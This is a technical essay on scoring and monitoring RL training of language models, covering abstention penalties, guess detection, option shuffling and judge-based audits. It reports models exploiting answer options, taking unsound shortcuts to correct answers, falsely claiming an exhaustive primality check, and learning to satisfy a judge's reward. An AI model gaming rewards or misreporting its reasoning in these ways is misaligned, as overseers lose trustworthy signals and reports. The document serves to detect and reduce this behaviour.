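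*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests setting the penalty for a wrong answer by the harm it would do, with 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. In a training set, the penalty's effect on honest attempts at hard items matters more. Let *w* be the solve rate, *t* the penalty, and *f* the share of failed attempts that end in a wrong answer rather than "I don't know". Working on the item then earns w − (1−w)ft on average. At a solve rate of 10%, this beats abstaining immediately only if *f* is below 1/3 for a penalty of 1/3, or below 1/9 for a penalty of 1. The model must therefore recognise more than two thirds of its failures at the lower penalty and more than eight ninths at the higher one. If it can't, its best strategy is to say "I don't know" without trying.

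### How models trained this way behave

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and varied the reward for abstaining. Each abstention reward gives the same threshold as one of the penalties in the table above. The results below are for Llama with retrieved documents in the prompt.

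| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, a penalty of 1 halved the wrong answers but lowered right answers by 3.7 points. Averaged across all four benchmarks, three of which weren't part of training, right answers fell further, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

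Wei and colleagues also tested comparison questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which are about as guessable as yes/no questions. The model trained with a penalty of 1 got 68.9% right and 16.5% wrong, against 49.5% and 39.8% before training. They don't report results for right-or-wrong rewards on these questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the option to abstain. They also measured only the answers, and fewer wrong guesses on factual questions don't guarantee sounder reasoning on mathematics.

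### When the model stops trying

The same rewards worked much less well in *KARL*, where Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, without supplying documents. Abstentions on the test questions rose from 32.5% to 83.0%, and right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, whereas right-or-wrong rewards raised right answers to 37.0%. With a batch size of 64, training soon reached 100% abstention. Every rollout then had the same reward, so learning stopped.

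They trace the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups have two reward values, so the size of the penalty cancels out, as it does when the model must always answer. One abstention among fifteen wrong answers gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone right answer would get, even if the penalty is tiny. Even in groups with right answers, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever the number of right answers is less than *t* times the number of wrong ones, which is common on hard items.

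Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the group of rollouts. Abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any rollout is right, and +1 if none is. They train half the data with right-or-wrong rewards at first, then switch all of it to the new rule. Llama-3.1-8B ended with 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong on Natural Questions, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed rewards. The model must still abstain sometimes after the first stage, because when all the data had right-or-wrong rewards, it stopped abstaining and never started again.

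This solution works poorly for multiple-choice items. With four options, eight blind guesses include at least one right answer about 90% of the time, so the rule would usually treat the question as solvable, reward the lucky guesses and penalize any rollouts that abstained.

The faster a model improves, the larger the penalty for wrong answers it can train under without learning to stop answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. The model began with 70.1% of its answers right, so the break-even penalty, at which answering and abstaining score the same on average, was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. At 1.25 times that penalty, the model needed to be right 75% of the time for answering to score better than abstaining. It passed that level within 40 steps and still answered 94% of the questions. At four times the break-even penalty, it needed 90% but reached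 only 80% and 77% in its two runs, and it had stopped answering by step 80.

Models start with much lower accuracy on the training sets discussed here. An item with a 10% solve rate has a break-even penalty of 0.11, but cancelling the value of a four-option guess takes a penalty of 0.33. With that exam penalty, answering any four-option item that the model solves less than a quarter of the time loses points on average, unless the model can tell which of its attempts failed. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements in which GPT-4's confidence on four-option questions was close to its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but they warn that later training can disturb this. Builders who use a penalty should probably start with a small one, keep items with right-or-wrong rewards in the mixture, and raise the penalty as accuracy improves. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the advantages to the difficulty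 of each question, which avoids choosing a penalty by hand.

Another approach is to let the model answer every question and state its confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a repair similar to a method by Damani and colleagues, which adds a Brier score to the reward for correctness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *r*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With equal weights, the reward is r − (c − r)². A guesser does best by stating its true chance of being right, *g*, which earns g² on average. A blind guess among four options then earns 1/16 instead of 1/4. Working on an item with a solve rate of 10% earns 0.10, more than the blind guess, if the model gives its failures a confidence of zero. A failure stated with full confidence loses one point, so this method also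 depends on the model recognising its failures. The confidence score must weigh less than correctness, or a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence can earn more than an honest attempt.

### Requiring the same choice after a shuffle

Shuffling the options each time an item appears is the simplest protection against a preference for certain letters, and it requires no change to the scoring. With *n* options, a policy that always answers A is then right one time in *n* on average, however skewed the original answer key was.

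Under a stricter rule, the model sees the same question with the options in several orders and earns the reward only if it picks the right option every time. A model that guesses at random and independently among four options passes two orders 1 time in 16 and three orders 1 time in 64. As with bundles of true/false statements, the rule protects less against guessing when the guesses are related. For example, a model that always discards the same two options and picks the longer of the other two will make the same choice in any order.

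In the earlier example with weak distractors, the model partly follows a preference and partly guesses at random, which gives a guess rate of 47.5%. If shuffling the options changes only the random guesses, requiring a correct answer in two orders lowers the rate to 38%, and adding more orders can't lower it below 35%. Only better distractors can do that.

Rerunning the whole rollout for each ordering of the options multiplies the compute. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by shuffling the options, reusing the model's reasoning and asking only for a new choice. The reward depends on whether the two choices agree and whether they are right. Ordinary GRPO had raised accuracy but made the reasoning and the answer agree less often. The new reward improved average scores over GRPO by 2.2 points on questions about videos and 1.5 points on mathematics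 problems with images.

Reusing the same reasoning for each answer order catches responses whose reasoning doesn't settle the answer or refers to it only by letter, but it misses lucky guesses that are written out in the reasoning. If the reasoning for the braking item ends with "probably 4.2 m/s²", the model will pick 4.2 in any order, and the guess still succeeds a quarter of the time. To make such guesses succeed less often, the model has to reason afresh for each order.

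*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) rewards reasoning that keeps leading to the same answer when the model samples again. Its analysis assumes that flawed reasoning leads to a random option, but a flawed elimination can lead to one option as consistently as a sound derivation. *CLARity* (2025) uses a small model to list the options the reasoning endorses, then penalises the response if they don't match the final choice or if the reasoning never clearly judges the options. This would catch a response that argues for C and answers B, but not one whose final choice follows from a bad reason for rejecting C.

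### Answers that hedge

A model can also raise its chance of being marked correct by giving several answers. Naming three of ten candidates raises the guess rate from 10% to 30% if the checker accepts the list, and it avoids most of any penalty for being wrong. A program that only checks whether the reference letter appears in the answer would mark "A, B, C or D" correct every time. For letters and numbers, the program should therefore accept only a single answer.

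Guessing is harder to prevent when answers are in words, because a model has to judge them. In its mathematics and science training, Reflection AI limits answers to 200 characters, or to three times the length of the reference for the few items with long references. For web-search tasks, a program compares the text after "The answer is:" with the reference. An exact match earns the reward at any length. Otherwise, the answer scores 0 if it is longer than 150 characters or 4.5 times the length of the reference, whichever is greater. Non-matching answers within the limit go to a judge model, whose prompt includes examples of hedged answers to reject.

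The length limits stop long answers that qualify every possibility, but they still allow lists of short answers. Two hundred characters can hold about 40 three-digit numbers, and 150 can hold eleven names as long as "Marie Curie". The judge has to reject those lists, as well as single answers that are too broad. If the reference is "appendicitis", the answer "an abdominal infection" is short and names only one thing, but it covers many diagnoses that the model hasn't ruled out.

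## Detecting guessing while a model trains

Some guessable items will get through the filters and rewrites, and a policy can get better at guessing them as it trains. The table lists five measurements that help detect this. The first three need only the training logs. The other two need extra sampling or a judge model, so it makes sense to run them only at saved checkpoints.

| Measurement | What to record | Pattern that suggests guessing |
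|---|---|---|
| Response length | Median tokens per response, by answer format | Responses to multiple-choice items shorten and responses to open items don't |
| Answer distribution | Share of each final answer, in rollouts and in references | The policy gives one answer much more often than the references do |
| Accuracy corrected for chance | Pass rate by format, minus expected lucky guesses | The corrected rate stays near zero and the raw rate looks healthy |
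| Accuracy with and without options | The same few hundred items in both formats | The gap widens |
| Judged sample | About 200 rewarded rollouts | The share with unsound reasoning rises |

Builders should take all five measurements before training starts. A value that is already high at step 0 comes from the items or the starting model, so only later changes can come from training.

### Response length and answer counts

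Weak distractors made responses shorter in Guo and colleagues' experiments, so falling length on multiple-choice items is a reasonable first warning of guessing. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) reports an experiment on open-ended problems that took correct responses from two 30-billion-parameter models, kept the first 90% of each chain of thought and generated a new ending. The new endings reached the right answer less often when the original response was short, which suggests that some short correct responses were partly luck.

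A model may also write less because it has learned to work efficiently, because the run penalises length, or because a change in sampling brought in easier items. Comparing the same items over time rules out the last cause. If accuracy on their open versions doesn't fall as the responses shorten, efficiency is a more likely explanation than guessing. Guessing doesn't always shorten responses, because a model that tries one candidate answer after another can write a lot.

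Counts of the policy's answers are useful when compared with the references for the same items. If 5% of the references are 1 and the policy answers 1 on 12% of its rollouts, at least 7% of all rollouts are wrong answers of 1. The policy may be guessing 1 by default, but a parser that cuts "1,024" to "1" or a common algebra mistake that makes everything cancel would produce the same excess. Reading 20 of the wrong answers should show which cause is responsible.

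A policy may be guessing even if its answers have the same distribution as the references. If A is the reference for 40% of the items, a policy that picks A at random 40% of the time matches that frequency. Shuffling the options removes this ambiguity, because each letter should then appear equally often.

A model's default answers are easiest to see when it has little else to go on. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, showed models four options without the question, one of which was "No other option is correct". That option was right 25% of the time, but reasoning models chose it 55.82% of the time on average and other models 30.05%. The reasoning models often wrote that this looked like a trick question, and that trick questions tend to have that answer. A builder should therefore count answers separately on the items that the policy rarely solves.

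### Accuracy corrected for chance

The earlier correction for guessing was too noisy for a single item, but it works for a whole format. Rearranged, it also gives the share of rewards that go to guesses, if every failed attempt ends in one. With *P* as the pass rate,

$$\text{share of rewards from guesses} = \frac{g\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-g)}$$

Suppose the policy attempts 2,000 four-option items once each and passes 40%. If a guess is right 1/4 of the time, the estimated solve rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, and half the rewards come from lucky guesses.

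Correcting the pass rate with a fixed guess rate can make the solve rate appear to rise when only guessing has improved. If the solve rate stays at 10% but the policy learns a pattern that raises its guess rate from 25% to 40%, the pass rate climbs from 32.5% to 46%. A correction that assumes 25% then gives a solve rate of 28%. A corrected rate near or below zero can have causes other than guessing, such as wrong references or distractors that match a mistake the model often makes.

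### The same items with and without options

Removing the options from the same questions avoids having to assume a guess rate. Raman and colleagues did this on a large scale, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one format the model saw the question and its options before reasoning, and in the other it saw only the question. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with the options, and the gap was larger still for reasoning models. (OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, since it scored 77.34% without options and could gain at most 23 points.)

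To allow for lucky guesses, Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{\text{MC}} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{\text{FT}}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Here *A*<sub>MC</sub> is accuracy with *k* options and *A*<sub>FT</sub> is accuracy without them. A model that scores 80% with four options and 50% without has E = 0.55 − 0.375 = 0.175, so the options add 17.5 percentage points more than random guessing would. Nearly every model still scored higher with options after a similar correction for random guessing.

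When a reasoning model is right with the options and wrong without them, a harmless explanation would be that it made a small slip, found that its result wasn't listed and picked the nearest option. This accounted for only about 23% of such cases. Harder distractors didn't reliably reduce exploitation. Reasoning models got more from the ten options of MMLU-Pro alone than other models got from the four of MMLU. According to the summary published with *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, a model's wrong choice is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made, which is a reason for caution about inferring errors from the distractors it picks.

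Part of the gap probably comes from grading. Raman and colleagues checked free-text answers with a program, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. They also had to drop questions that make no sense without their options, which cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Using the options can take real knowledge, as Balepur and colleagues found when they read models' reasoning from the options alone.

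In a training run, the change in the gap matters more than its size, because strict grading inflates the gap by a similar amount at every checkpoint. About 300 convertible items are enough to detect a large change, since they give a 30-point gap a standard error of about 3 points. If the gap widens, the builder should read some failures on the open versions before attributing the change to guessing, because a policy trained mostly to answer with letters may have lost the ability to format a written answer.

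### Reading the reasoning behind right answers

None of these measurements examines the reasoning itself. The most detailed model for doing so is a study of science benchmarks by Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They call a solution hacked if its answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning that the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that doesn't establish the answer. They found five recurring strategies:

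- **Numerical search:** the model evaluates an expression repeatedly until it finds the answer, where the problem calls for a derivation.
- **Enumeration:** it tries candidates and stops at the first that fits, without checking the rest.
- **Pattern guessing:** it turns a few cases into a general rule. One model listed 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guessed a formula involving the golden ratio.
- **Formula guessing:** it assumes a formula and tests it. Another model claimed a known result for the longest tour of 1,038 points on a circle, and checked it only for 4, 6 and 8 points.
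- **Answer guessing:** it recalls a plausible answer and checks only that it fits. Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal, a model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the percentage and never calculated it for the carbonate or the nitrate.

A sixth category covers other shortcuts, such as dropping one of the problem's conditions without saying so. A technique that is a shortcut in one solution can be sound in another. For example, a model that derives an equation linking the two parts of a salt before trying iron has already narrowed the candidates.

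Experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry labelled 300 solutions by three leading models and judged 35.2% of them hacked. Ren and colleagues deliberately oversampled solutions that an early version of their automatic judge had flagged, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models take shortcuts. The final judge is a majority vote of three models, none of which votes on its own solutions. It is given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, so it can't treat a matching answer as evidence of good reasoning.

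This judge found 61% of the hacks that experts had confirmed, and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Its recall was 76% in mathematics but 44% in chemistry, where detecting a shortcut may require calculating the properties of rival compounds. In one mathematics solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An early version of the judge accepted this, but an expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1,867. Ren and colleagues used the case to tighten the final judge's instructions.

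The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. The harder sets included solutions from weaker models, which accounts for some of the increase. With only the strongest current version from each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. Among correct answers, which RLVR would reward, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

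Weaker models took shortcuts more often when stuck, but stronger models gained more from them. In the paper, GPT-4.1 reached the right answer about 7% of the time with shortcuts and 14% with clean solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached it 43% of the time with shortcuts and 42% with clean solutions. When the two rates are this close, an answer-only reward does little to favor clean solutions, though the comparison mixes problems of different difficulty.

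### Answers that are easy to check

The rate also varied with the kind of answer. The judge flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and 42% on the mathematics problems in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for than formulas, though they treat this as a pattern, not proof of a cause. Searching and pattern guessing made up about a quarter of the mathematics hacks and at most 7% elsewhere, probably because mathematics problems more often let a model test a candidate answer with little work.

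A large answer space doesn't always prevent guessing. If a question has a million possible answers, a single blind guess has a negligible chance of being right, but a model that can test candidates against the question may try hundreds within one response. The guess test allows no reasoning, so it would not flag such a question.

### What an instruction against shortcuts removed

Ren and colleagues also told models not to take shortcuts and let them answer that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. On a challenging set of mathematics problems, the strictest instruction cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, but correct answers reached without shortcuts fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. The detailed results for all three subjects show a smaller effect: accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and shortcut-free correct answers fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Much of the lost accuracy had therefore come from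 shortcuts, but the instruction also prevented some genuine solutions. In physics, shortcut-free correct answers fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

A builder could run the same comparison on a checkpoint. If accuracy drops sharply under the instruction but the number of clean solutions barely changes, much of the reward was coming from shortcuts. A model that has become too ready to give up would also produce fewer clean solutions.

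The study is a limited guide to training because it covers finished models on benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues only conjecture that RLVR taught those models to take shortcuts. Their comparison of successive versions gives this conjecture mixed support. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three Gemini versions, while Claude Opus's share fell for three versions and then rose.

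Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack is also open to dispute. In one of their main examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. They call this a hack, but a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer is correct, and many mathematicians would accept the solution. Their definition also permits eliminating listed options, so anyone auditing multiple-choice rollouts must tell the judge which eliminations count as unsound.

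### A worked audit of 200 rollouts

Suppose a builder draws 200 rewarded rollouts from one checkpoint, one per item, and the judge flags 50 of them. The flag rate is 25%, but some flags are false and some spurious rewards go unnoticed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction from medical testing. Let *p* be the flag rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-flag rate, the share of sound rollouts that it flags. The estimated spurious-reward rate is

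$$\hat\pi = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Ren and colleagues' judge caught 63 of 103 hacked solutions and flagged 32 of 190 clean ones, so *r* = 0.612 and *f* = 0.168. The estimate is (0.25 − 0.168) / (0.612 − 0.168), or about 18%.

Dividing the flag rate by recall alone would have given 41%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) explains that this shortcut holds only if the judge never flags a sound response, but this judge would flag about 34 of 200 rollouts even if every one were sound. At these error rates, the judge's uncorrected flag rate overstates the spurious share when the true share is below 30% and understates it above that, so the error rates alone don't support Ren and colleagues' description of all their rates as lower bounds. They may still be right, since the judge flagged so few easy problems that its false-flag rate there must be far below 17%.

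The standard error combines the uncertainty in the flag rate with the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{r-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \hat\pi^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}$$

Here *n* = 200 rollouts, *m*₀ = 190 clean calibration solutions and *m*₁ = 103 hacked ones. The standard error is 8.8 percentage points. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is about 1% to 36%.

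| Audit | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| This judge, 200 rollouts | 1% to 36% |
| This judge, 2,000 rollouts | 6% to 29% |
| A judge with 90% recall and 5% false flags, 200 rollouts | About 11% to 26% |
| People read all 200 and find 37 spurious | 14% to 24% |

For a single audit, people should read the 200 rollouts themselves, because calibrating the judge took more than 200 labels. The judge is worthwhile when the builder wants to repeat the audit at many checkpoints or for many formats, but its error rates may not carry over between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration across models assumes the judge makes the same errors on each, and that the correction becomes unstable when *r* and *f* are close together. A policy's writing changes as it trains, so the builder should relabel a small sample at later checkpoints.

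If the audit includes several rollouts per item, rollouts of the same item aren't independent, and the interval above is too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a similar problem with several reviews of one scientific paper. It resamples whole papers 10,000 times and recalculates the corrected rate each time. The same procedure works with items in place of papers.

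### Following the rate through a run

Studies that judged samples from real training runs found different trends in how often reasoning was flawed. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems and had a larger model look for invalid steps in rollouts with correct answers. Around 30% of these rollouts were flawed throughout training, although accuracy rose steadily. Wen and colleagues trained a larger model on the same kind of problem and found that sound reasoning became more common. The two studies used different judges, and Ding and colleagues found that many judges flag trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction.

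The share of passing responses that are flawed can stay constant while flawed responses become more common overall. If that share stays at 30% and the pass rate doubles from 30% to 60%, flawed responses go from 9% to 18% of all rollouts. The builder should therefore track both shares. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), however, describes training on code tests that accepted some wrong solutions, where the amount of reward going to wrong solutions stayed flat throughout.

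When the measurements point to guessing, the builder can return to the items or act on the rollouts directly. Ding and colleagues tried scoring responses with right answers but flawed reasoning as wrong, which slowed early progress on AIME 2024 but led to a higher score later. Their final method gives 1 to a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 to a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 to a wrong answer. Under GRPO, a right answer with flawed reasoning then gets a positive advantage when the group has more wrong answers than sound ones, and a negative advantage when it has more sound ones. The model can therefore learn from its lucky answers early on. But once a judge's verdict is part of the reward, the policy may learn to write reasoning that satisfies that judge, so the monitoring audit needs a different judge or human reviewers.
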